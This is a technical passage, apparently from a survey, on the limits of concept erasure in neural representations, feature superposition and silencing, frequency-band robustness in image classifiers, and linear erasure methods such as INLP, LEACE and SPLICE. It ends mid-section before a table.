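I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;Y,Z) = I(R;Z) + I(R;Y|Z) = I(R;Y|Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z).

The first step holds because R contains at least as much information about profession and gender together as about profession alone. The next two steps split that information into a part about gender, which is zero, and a part about profession once gender is known. This second part cannot exceed the uncertainty about profession that remains once gender is known.

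Suppose a group is half surgeons and half nurses, and also half men and half women. If 80% of the men are surgeons and 80% of the women are nurses, H(Y|Z) is 0.72 bits, so fully erasing gender must lose at least 0.28 of the 1 bit of information about profession. If both shares are 90%, the minimum loss is 0.53 bits.

These figures are lower limits, and even the best possible eraser loses considerably more. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that for two-valued Y and Z the smallest achievable loss is Δ × H(Z), where Δ is the difference between the share of surgeons among men and the share among women. At 80% agreement Δ is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6 bits, and at 90% it is 0.8 bits.

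One can build the best representation for the 80% case by hand, using three labels. "Nurse" goes to all the male nurses, who are 20% of the men, and to female nurses making up 20% of the women. "Surgeon" goes to all the female surgeons, who are 20% of the women, and to male surgeons making up 20% of the men. The remaining male surgeons and female nurses, 60% of each sex, get "unknown". Each label covers the same share of men and women, so knowing the label doesn't help predict gender. A classifier using these labels would be right about profession 70% of the time, because it would get the 40% of people labeled "nurse" or "surgeon" right and guess correctly for half of the rest.

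This eraser needs gender as an input to hide it. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that an eraser given only profession would have to discard everything about profession to reveal nothing about gender. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a representation that keeps profession in full must carry at least I(Y;Z) bits about gender, which is 0.28 bits in the 80% case.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that fully erasing a concept Z from a representation X can keep at most H(X|Z) bits of X, though not every dataset allows an eraser to reach that limit. A two-valued gender label accounts for at most 1 bit, and a representation with hundreds of entries may hold far more, but that bit can be most of what the owner needed to know about profession.

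The limit does not bind an eraser that only has to defeat linear classifiers. Such an eraser must bring the covariance between the representation and gender to zero, which is a much weaker condition than carrying no information about gender. In the 80% example, let y be +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse, and let z be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Their covariance is 0.6. Now replace the representation with the single number

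r = y − 0.6z.

The covariance of r with z is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would give r zero weight if fitted to predict gender from it. Yet r is 0.4 for male surgeons, 1.6 for female surgeons, −0.4 for female nurses and −1.6 for male nurses. Its sign always identifies the profession, so no information about profession is lost. Its exact value also identifies the gender.

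Even the simple rule "guess a man whenever r is positive" would be right 80% of the time. The linear guarantee covers classifiers fitted to minimise a standard measure of error, so a cut-off chosen another way may still work. SPLICE relies on the same difference between covariance and information, and its guarantee holds if no direction in the whitened space is related to both gender and profession.

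### The geometric limit on linear edits

A linear edit can also do damage when the two kinds of information are statistically independent, because their directions may overlap. Let u be the direction to keep and v the direction to remove, both of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Orthogonal removal subtracts from u its part along v and leaves u − ρv. The squared length of what remains is

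1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

An oblique projection can avoid this shrinkage. Suppose a linear map P removes v completely and leaves u unchanged. Then P maps u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to u, which has length 1. The norm of P, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is therefore at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove this bound in *Hidden, Not Deleted* and give a map that attains it.

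| Cosine between the directions | Length left after orthogonal removal | Smallest norm that keeps u exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| −1 | 0 | Impossible |

At −1 the two requirements contradict each other, because the directions are opposite and any linear map that sends one to zero also sends the other to zero.

Stretching matters because it also amplifies other information and noise along the stretched direction. At a cosine of 0.95, an oblique projection can make a small disturbance 3.2 times as large before it reaches the next layer. An owner can forbid all stretching, but removing v then damages u. Samanta and colleagues' more general bound implies that a map that removes v completely without stretching anything must move u by at least 0.2 at a cosine of 0.6, and by at least 0.69 at 0.95.

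The slanted gender arrow from the first section, (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.6 with the medical direction, (1, 0). The oblique projection that maps (m, g) to (m − 0.75g, 0) removes the arrow, leaves the medical direction unchanged and has a norm of 1.25. It still maps the biographies at (5, 3) and (2, −1) to the same point, now (2.75, 0). They differ by five times the gender arrow, so every linear map that removes the arrow merges them. An oblique projection can therefore preserve a chosen direction, but it cannot preserve a distinction that lies along the removed one.

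Whitening made the arrows (2, 1) and (2, −1) perpendicular, so in the new units one can remove either without changing the other. In the original units, that removal is still an oblique projection with a norm of 1.25, which means it can lengthen a vector by up to 25%.

### Superposition

Superposition is when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks and offered it as a reason why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It presented superposition as likely to occur in real models too, but the exact arrangements of directions as much less certain to carry over. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, since the 45-degree rotation produces such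 neurons without any overlap between directions.

Networks can work despite the overlap when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the layer stores h = A − B. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). Both results are correct unless A and B occur together, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent.

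If each feature occurs in one input in ten, the ReLU readouts explain 89% of the variance in each feature. If each occurs in one input in a hundred, they explain 99%. The best linear readout explains 50% however rare the features are. A linear classifier may therefore do poorly only because the information is stored in a form it cannot read.

In a wide layer, the unavoidable overlap between any two features can be tiny. For 10,000 directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, a general bound on unit vectors guarantees only that at least one pair has a cosine of 0.035 or more in absolute value. With an overlap that small, removing one direction would barely change the other.

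But features that tend to occur together often overlap much more than they have to. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. With few dimensions, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks placed related words close together. "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. In a smaller test with 12 features, the overlap disappeared once the network had one dimension per feature.

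Gender and profession are related in the same way, so they probably overlap more than two arbitrary features would. Removing one may also remove part of what the other depends on. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes that modifying one feature in superposition inevitably perturbs others. This is true of edits along a shared direction, but a developer can also leave the representation unchanged and edit the later weights that read it.

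### Silencing an output without removing the feature

Samanta and colleagues compared these two kinds of edit in an autoencoder small enough to trace completely. Its encoder compresses an input of 16 features into four numbers. Each feature is present 10% of the time, with a size between 0.2 and 1. To reconstruct the input, the network has a separate readout for each feature. Each readout takes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU.

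The researchers placed features A and B in exactly opposite directions, held the encoder fixed, and tried to remove B while keeping A. They used AUROC to measure how well B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. AUROC is the chance that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over 30 models.

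| Intervention | AUROC for B | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's readout towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, and so did applying LEACE, which blocks linear prediction of B while changing the representation as little as possible. The LEACE result is consistent with the method's guarantees, which do not cover information that shares a direction with its target.

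Training the readout reduced B's output almost to zero, where it no longer distinguished anything, and left the error on A unchanged. Both results follow from the design, though together they look ideal. Because the encoder is fixed, A's readout receives no signal from the penalty on B. The representation cannot change either, so it still holds whatever information it had about B.

The training had mostly pushed B's weighted sum below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. In a larger set of 100 such models, B still raised its own weighted sum in every model. The researchers then restored a single number, the bias that B's readout had before suppression. This raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815 in the larger set and from 0.504 to 0.820 in the table's 30 models. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

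The recovery was incomplete, partly because A and B share an axis. The pair makes the same contribution to the representation when A is 0.3 and B is absent as when A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, so no readout can give the right answer in both cases.

When the researchers replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, B's output grew, but it responded more strongly to A than to B, with an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than chance. A larger output alone is therefore not evidence of recovery, and a test of whether a model has lost a feature needs inputs both with and without the feature.

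Having A and B point in opposite directions made removing B harmful, but B could be hidden without this. When A and B were at right angles, restoring the bias still raised AUROC from 0.504 to 0.811. The result depended more on the rest of the network. With an extra trainable layer before the readout, restoring the bias raised AUROC to only 0.538. With GELU, a smoother alternative to the ReLU, suppression made B's output tiny but left its AUROC at 0.851, so the output still distinguished B. In 30 models that had learned their own encoders, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression.

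Training the encoder during suppression changed the outcome much more. When the encoder learned as fast as the readouts, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear classifier trained on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

This collapse did not require the penalty on B's output. The researchers took models in which B's readout was already suppressed and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's, and the length of B's direction still fell to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from every input, the length stayed at 0.2, and when they trained only B's output, it fell no further than 0.176. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared space only interfered with reconstructing them, and training reduced that interference by shrinking B's direction. Features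 like "December" and "Christmas" might not fade in this way, because each helps to reconstruct the other.

Even after the collapse, a more flexible classifier built from decision trees could detect B with an AUROC of 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding noise equal to 10% of the representation's original typical size reduced the score to about 0.50. These results show that information can remain in a model after it stops appearing in the output. They don't predict how easily anyone could recover information from a language model, because the networks were small, the data was artificial, and restoring the bias required a saved copy of the earlier model.

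## Frequency bands in images

We can split a photograph into coarse and fine patterns that do not overlap, whereas directions inside a network can overlap. Filtering relies on this split. It is harder to show that the coarse patterns are the core information and the fine ones are incidental.

### The Fourier transform and a low-pass filter

Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 9, 7, 3 and 1. The finest possible pattern in a row of four is +1, −1, +1, −1. Its strength is the average of the pixel values after each is multiplied by the matching entry, which is (9 − 7 + 3 − 1)/4 = 1. Subtracting one copy of the pattern gives 8, 8, 2, 2. This removes the finest variation but keeps the drop from light to dark.

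The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes the same kind of measurement for every pattern of stripes that an image can hold. For an image of N by N pixels, the formula is

X[u,v] = Σₘ Σₙ x[m,n] e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N).

Here x[m,n] is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n. The exponential represents a wave that repeats u times down the image and v times across it. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by the wave's value there and adding the products gives a complex coefficient. Its size, the amplitude, is the strength of the wave's stripes in the image, and its angle, the phase, gives their position.

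A low-pass filter has four steps:

1. Compute the coefficients, separately for each colour channel.
2. Arrange them on a grid with the average brightness in the centre, so that frequency increases with distance from the centre.
3. Set every coefficient beyond a chosen radius to zero.
4. Reverse the transform to get an image back.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 Fourier coefficients per channel. A low-pass filter with a radius of 50 keeps about 16% of them and removes all stripe patterns that repeat more often than about every four and a half pixels. A filter with a radius of 30 keeps about 6%.

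A high-pass filter keeps what the low-pass filter discards, and the two filtered images add up exactly to the original. They are also orthogonal as vectors of pixels. This makes it easy to isolate one band and change it alone, but the mathematics doesn't link either band to the information needed for a task.

### Why fine detail came under suspicion

One reason to distrust high frequencies is that noise easily swamps them. Photographs have most of their energy, or squared amplitude, in the low frequencies, while white noise, which changes every pixel independently, has the same energy at every frequency. White noise therefore obscures fine detail but barely affects broad shapes. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, measured the ratio of image energy to perturbation energy for several kinds of corruption and deliberate attack, and found that it fell steeply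 as frequency rose. Luo therefore treats low-frequency features as robust and high-frequency ones as non-robust, but adds that low frequencies alone cannot give high accuracy.

The other reason comes from adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these attacks exploit non-robust features, patterns that people cannot see but that predict the right label in ordinary photographs. On this view, the classifier uses these patterns because they help it predict labels, which is what it learned to do, so it has no defect that a cleaner training run would fix.

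A non-robust feature can keep working on new photographs from the same source and fail only when someone tampers with them, so it is not necessarily spurious. Whether it counts as incidental depends on whether the model will face tampering.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that classifiers can perform well above chance using either band alone. They trained and tested models on severely filtered images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. With only low frequencies, the images looked like globs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%. With only high frequencies, the images looked almost blank to a person, but accuracy was about 50%.

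Yin and colleagues also tested the belief that adversarial perturbations are a high-frequency phenomenon. Perturbations against an ordinary classifier did have more of their energy in high frequencies than photographs do. But perturbations against a classifier trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, had a spectrum much like a photograph's. Attackers target whichever frequency bands the model is weak in. Since the ordinary classifier was sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, they expected an attacker to find errors easily in the lower bands too. This explains why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed as a defence.

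### Robustness in one band at the cost of another

Making a classifier more robust to corruption in one frequency band can make it less robust in another. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on corrupted images. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
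|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 70 | 73 | 90 | 82 |
| With random noise added | 94 | 92 | 79 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 82 | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 81 | 88 | 95 | 95 |

Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Adversarial training and training with noise both pushed the models to rely on low frequencies. This improved their performance on noise and blur but worsened it on fog. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mix of image transformations and favours no band by design, did better than ordinary training on all four corruptions.

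Filtering the input had a similar effect. On ImageNet, a model with a low-pass filter in front of it scored 60% on images seen through frosted glass, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. It did worse than the ordinary model on images in fog (40% compared with 57%) and on clean images (71% compared with 76%).

Knowing a corruption's frequency band is not enough to make a model robust to it. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The noise's patterns were arranged at random, whereas real fog has a particular spatial structure.

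### Evidence that low frequencies generalise better

Luo trained a ResNet-18 on each of two altered versions of the STL10 photograph dataset. One version kept each image's low frequencies and took its high frequencies from another training image chosen at random. The other did the reverse. Both networks reached high accuracy on the training images, so either band held enough information to fit the labels. The low-frequency network did better on new images and was more robust to added noise.

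This is the most direct evidence for the split, though the comparison favours the low band. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so the high-frequency network had to ignore a strong, misleading picture of something else, while the low-frequency network only had to ignore faint detail.

Regularisation gives weaker support. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, which penalises large weights. The energy of the high-frequency patterns in the first layer's weights grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. Weight decay raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%, and its advantage was more than 6% on blurred, low-resolution images. Under Gaussian noise, which affects all frequencies, the model with weight decay got worse faster than the one without.

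Lu interprets weight decay as a low-pass filter. But weight decay shrinks weights at every frequency, and the measure covers only high-frequency energy, so it cannot show that the shrinkage was selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, held back high-frequency growth almost as much as weight decay did, but the model's accuracy was 91.7%, slightly below that of the model trained with neither method. Suppressing fine patterns in the weights was therefore not enough to improve accuracy.

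The result under noise also differs from that of Yin and colleagues, whose low-pass filter improved accuracy on noisy images. The filter removes part of the noise before the image reaches the network, whereas a network whose weights favour coarse patterns still receives all of it, including the part in the low frequencies.

### Two meanings of frequency

Many arguments for low frequencies rely on spectral bias, the finding that networks learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency here refers to the function from input to output, and it is low when the output changes slowly as the input changes. A network could learn a low-frequency function of an image's finest detail, so the finding does not imply that networks learn an image's coarse patterns first.

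Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested which image frequencies a network learns first. They divided the spectrum into four bands and generated four sets of artificial images, each with four classes. In each set, one class had frequencies from a single band, which made it easy to distinguish from the others. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four sets, even when its band was the highest, so it started with the frequencies that most easily separated the classes.

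Photographs of zebras have unusually high energy in the middle and high frequencies, while photographs of hummingbirds have unusually low energy at almost every frequency. In a set of ten classes, networks learned to distinguish these two earlier than most of the others.

### Shortcuts that help on one test and hurt on another

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a model to recognise a class. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) searches for such sets in models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The method cuts the spectrum into patches, tries many random selections of 60% of the patches, and keeps the selections that let the model classify best. It then repeats the search within those selections, using smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain for each class.

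The researchers counted a class as having a shortcut if a model still recognised most of its images from those frequencies alone. The most extreme case was "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the full images and 94% of the filtered ones, so the other 95% of the spectrum was making it less accurate.

Some of that 94% may come from the filter itself, which can put a class's typical pattern into any picture. In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues filtered images of other classes with the frequencies chosen for "container ship" and "Siamese cat", and the predictions shifted towards those two classes.

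In the 2025 study, classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs, on corrupted images and under a simple adversarial attack. The two groups did about equally well on sketches, and the classes with shortcuts did worse on cartoons, paintings and toys. Wang and colleagues attribute this to texture, because most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which the first three tests mostly preserve. But the two groups contain different classes, and some classes may be easier to recognise in photographs with or without a shortcut.

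The model that relied most on shortcuts, a compact transformer called CCT, was 57.7% accurate on corrupted images, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 that had similar accuracy on clean images. Deleting shortcut frequencies would therefore have removed something useful for most of these tests. A model's owner has a reason to reduce its reliance on these frequencies if they expect it to process drawings as well as photographs, but not if they expect only grainy photographs.

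### When the broad patterns are the misleading ones

In some fields, the opposite of the usual advice applies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine, repeating patterns matter more than outlines, including slides of bowel tissue, fabric samples and photographs of the ground. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform, to remove frequencies from both the training and test images, and trained a new network at each level of removal.

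Networks trained on the full images relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers associate with background features such as shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images. On the tissue slides, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On images with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, the gain was up to 40%.

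The gain on ordinary test images is important because giving up a spurious feature usually lowers a model's accuracy on data like its training data, where the feature still works. Here, the networks had relied on broad patterns that predicted less well than the fine ones, even on such data.

The low frequencies also held useful information that networks could use, so removing the high ones hardly reduced accuracy. Either band could support a fairly good classifier, but the better one needed the fine detail that a low-pass filter removes.

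The benefit also varied between datasets. Removing the lowest frequencies changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%. For galaxy and satellite images, it lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images but raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. Large pretrained models differed too. On ground images, DinoV2 improved slightly, DinoV3 barely changed, and CLIP's accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy also fell sharply on tissue slides for CONCH, a model made for pathology.

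Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP and CONCH are heavily biased towards low frequencies. However, they kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a final layer, so the models may never have learned to represent images with frequencies removed. A sharp fall in performance could come from unfamiliarity with such images as well as from dependence on the missing frequencies.

### Models that answer questions about images

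If high frequencies were a model's main weakness, corrupting them should change its answers most. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They used 500 photographs from GQA and 500 computer-drawn scenes of simple solids from CLEVR. For each image, they asked eight questions and made 78 corrupted versions. They grouped the corruptions by the frequency band each mainly affected and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer moved in either direction.

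| Model and images | Low | Middle | High | Spread over all bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, CLEVR | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 8B, CLEVR | 1.32 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 1.63 |
| 2B, GQA | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 8B, GQA | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

High-frequency corruption changed the answers least in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the smaller model on CLEVR, low-frequency corruption changed them least.

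This does not directly contradict the older work. Bucarelli and colleagues point out that much of what earlier researchers called high frequency falls into their middle bands, where corruption had a large effect. Only about 4% of the observations were in the high group. The corruptions also had preset severities, so the high-frequency ones may have altered the images less overall.

Their explanation is that the model's attention acts as a filter. They applied the Fourier transform to the map of where the model attends when it reads the question, and found only 3% to 5% of the energy in the highest band. The overlap between this spectrum and the corruption's spectrum correlated with how far the answers moved, at 0.26 to 0.42. But on GQA the attention map is a grid of only 12 by 16 patches, so its highest band describes attention that alternates between neighbouring patches, which is far coarser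 than pixel-level detail.

Wrapping the question in polite filler, such as a request to read carefully, cut the variance of the movement by 70% to 81% in the larger model. An owner could therefore make the model steadier without filtering the image.

### Images that a blur can correct

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of the split. Earlier work mostly treated non-robust features as aids that models rely on with ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* examines whether these features can also mislead a model when nobody has tampered with the picture.

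Researchers compared two versions of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to faint patterns. The two models' answers divide the images into four groups.

| Group | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 |
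| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 |

Using these names means assuming part of the conclusion. A "spurious" image is one that only the ordinary model classifies correctly, perhaps by relying on a brittle cue. But ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and telling them apart may require coat texture.

Zhang and colleagues then blurred the images and retested the ordinary model. With a radius of 50, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed images and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the common images. With a stricter radius of 30, it fell to 23.7% on the spurious images. The way the researchers chose the groups determined the starting values, so accuracy could only rise on the jammed images and only fall on the other two groups. Still, the large fall on the spurious images shows that the model's correct answers there depended on fine detail.

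The next experiment tested whether the misleading detail would work in other images. Adding the high frequencies of a jammed image to the low frequencies of a common one produced the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. Recombining a jammed image's own high and low frequencies preserved the error in 99.9% of cases.

Small changes in framing had a large effect on which images were in the jammed group. When the researchers cropped 2% from the images, enlarged them to the original size and regrouped them, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 new ones joined it. After an 8% crop, only 35% of the images in either the old or the new group were in both, though the group was still about the same size.

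Which images are jammed also depends on the model. Across 17 comparisons with different networks and strengths of adversarial training, the jammed group was always about 3% to 5% of the images, but the groups for different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images.

### A locked pattern or a close decision

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by "spectral-spatial locking", meaning that a fine pattern misleads the model only when it has both the right frequency and the right position relative to the rest of the image. Blurring removes the pattern, cropping moves it, and grafting puts it in the wrong surroundings.

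If an image 224 pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, stripes that repeat 100 times across it move by almost half a cycle, which nearly swaps light and dark, while stripes that repeat twice move by less than a hundredth of a cycle. A 2% crop moves details near the edge by about two pixels, so it can disrupt a fine pattern while leaving broad shapes almost where they were.

A simpler explanation for the flipped predictions requires no special pattern. A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score, and an image is near a decision boundary when the top two scores are close. Choosing images on which two fairly accurate models disagree is a good way to collect images near a boundary, and almost any small change will flip the predictions for some of them.

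This explanation accounts for the reshuffling without further assumptions. The crop moved 34% of the small jammed group out and a similar number of images in, which was 1.8% of the much larger remainder. An image could also leave the group because the adversarially trained model started getting it wrong, so leaving does not always mean that the ordinary model recovered.

The grafting test does little to distinguish between the two accounts. Recombining an image's own parts returns the same image, apart from rounding, so the 99.9% result only confirms that the procedure works. The hosts were images that both models had classified correctly, and many were probably far from any decision boundary. Detail that only changes the label of images near a boundary would be unlikely to change the label of an image far from one, let alone change it to one particular wrong label out of 999.

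The model's confidence weakly supports the same conclusion. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.517 on jammed images and 0.661 on spurious ones. But with an average of 0.517, the model could still have made many errors by a wide margin, and some kind of evidence must have produced any such errors.

Both explanations could be partly true, since a fine pattern in a certain position might decide a close case. A test could compare jammed images with other errors whose top two scores were equally close, changing the low and the high frequencies by equal amounts. If the jammed images recovered mainly when the high frequencies changed, and the other errors did not show this pattern, that would support locking. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison, so the simpler explanation is safer for now.

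An owner can decide whether to blur a classifier's inputs without answering this question. Blurring at a radius of 50 corrected errors on about 680 jammed images but caused errors on about 4,900 common ones. To offset those errors, it would have had to correct more than 40% of the images that both models got wrong, before counting any losses among the spurious images.

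## Linear subspaces and concept erasure

Unlike frequency bands, which are the same for every image, the directions that carry gender differ between models, so researchers have to learn them from labelled examples. Most concept erasure methods aim for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept from a representation better than a constant guess. Researchers can test exactly whether a representation meets this condition.

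### Equal averages and linear guardedness

Let x be a biography's representation, and let z be 1 for men and 0 for women. If p is the share of men, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of men and women, then

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to linear guardedness.

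Suppose first that the averages are equal. A linear classifier scores each biography with a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, so men and women have the same average score. The usual measures of error are convex, so spreading scores around an average never reduces the average error. A constant guess that gives everyone the average score would therefore do at least as well as the classifier.

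If the averages differ, a linear classifier can beat the best constant guess. Tilting the constant score slightly, so that it rises in the direction from the women's average to the men's, raises men's scores on average and lowers women's, which reduces the error.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, some difference between the averages usually remains, and it tends to be larger when the representation has many entries and the fitting data has few examples.

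### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* calls its repeated search iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round projects the representations onto the latest classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. The rounds stop when no new classifier predicts better than a constant guess.

To use INLP on a profession classifier, one freezes the network, applies the combined projection before the last layer and retrains that layer.

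One round of INLP is rarely enough, because the direction a classifier uses is usually not the difference between the averages. Suppose the biographies have a medical number m and a gender number g, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The women's average is higher than the men's by (1, 1). A least-squares classifier would use the direction (1, 4), giving g more weight because it varies less. Removing (1, 4) leaves only the direction (4, −1), along which the averages still differ. INLP then needs a second round, which in two dimensions deletes everything. A model with hundreds of dimensions allows more rounds, but each one removes another dimension.

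### LEACE and whitening

For a two-valued concept, LEACE removes only one direction, the difference between the averages. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean representation and W is the whitening matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance between x and z. LEACE whitens the representation, finds the part that lies along the concept's direction, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it.

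LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the representations of any linear map, with or without a constant shift. In the example, every such map that equalizes the averages and removes only one direction subtracts a multiple of (1, 1) from each biography. With m and g measured from their averages, an orthogonal projection subtracts (0.5m + 0.5g) times (1, 1), for a mean squared change of 2.5. LEACE subtracts (0.2m + 0.8g) times (1, 1), for a mean squared change of 1.6. It relies mostly on the gender number, so it subtracts less from biographies that stand out only for being very medical.

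LEACE lowered the accuracy of profession classification on BERT representations of the biographies from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced a measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Gender was still linearly guarded, so linear guardedness alone does not ensure that a classifier treats men and women in the same profession alike.

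### SPLICE

LEACE takes no account of the task. SPLICE adds a label y, such as profession, and looks for a projection P that meets two constraints:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The first puts the gender direction in the projection's kernel, the set of vectors it sends to zero. The second puts the profession direction in its range, the set of vectors it can produce. Of the projections that meet both constraints, the one that changes the representations least is

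P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U span the whitened directions orthogonal to the gender covariance. The columns of V span the whitened profession covariance and every direction orthogonal to both covariances.

A solution exists only if the two whitened covariances share no direction, since no map can both delete a vector and leave it unchanged. For a two-valued profession label, this means the covariances must not be parallel. With many professions, the condition also fails if the gender direction is a combination of profession directions.

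Suppose profession varies only with the medical number, so its direction is (1, 0). The table compares SPLICE with LEACE and with SAL, which is an orthogonal projection when the concept has two values. Here d = m − g.

| Method | (m, g) becomes | Mean squared change | (1, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0.5d, −0.5d) | 2.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| LEACE | (0.8d, −0.2d) | 1.6 | (0.8, −0.2) |
| SPLICE | (d, 0) | 2.0 | (1, 0) |

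All three outputs contain only d. A last layer fitted afterwards can rescale any of them into any other, so it makes the same predictions from each. Holstege and colleagues proved this equivalence more generally for layers refitted without a penalty on large weights, provided that the best fit is unique. SPLICE therefore retains no more linear information about profession than LEACE does, and differs only in keeping that information where the original representation had it.

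This can still matter when the last layer has a penalty on large weights. To produce d, the layer needs weights of length 1 after SPLICE, 1.21 after LEACE and 1.41 after SAL, so the penalty for producing d is largest after SAL.

The earlier experiment on professors' biographies used such a penalty. Holstege and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, identifying toxic comments in English, German and French while removing information about the language. For both tasks, they used test data in which task and concept were uncorrelated. SPLICE's advantage grew with the correlation in the training data, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst combination of task and concept. According to their theorem, this advantage depends on the penalty.

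### Whether SPLICE preserves factual gender

Holstege and colleagues ran their test on Llama models with the last layer frozen, using unfinished sentences about people in various professions. Each profession had a stereotype score, for how strongly stereotype links it to men, and a factual score, for how strongly the word's meaning does. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, and "waiter" has a high factual score. They then used regression to estimate how much each score affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she".

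The table shows how many times higher those odds became when the factual score rose by one unit.

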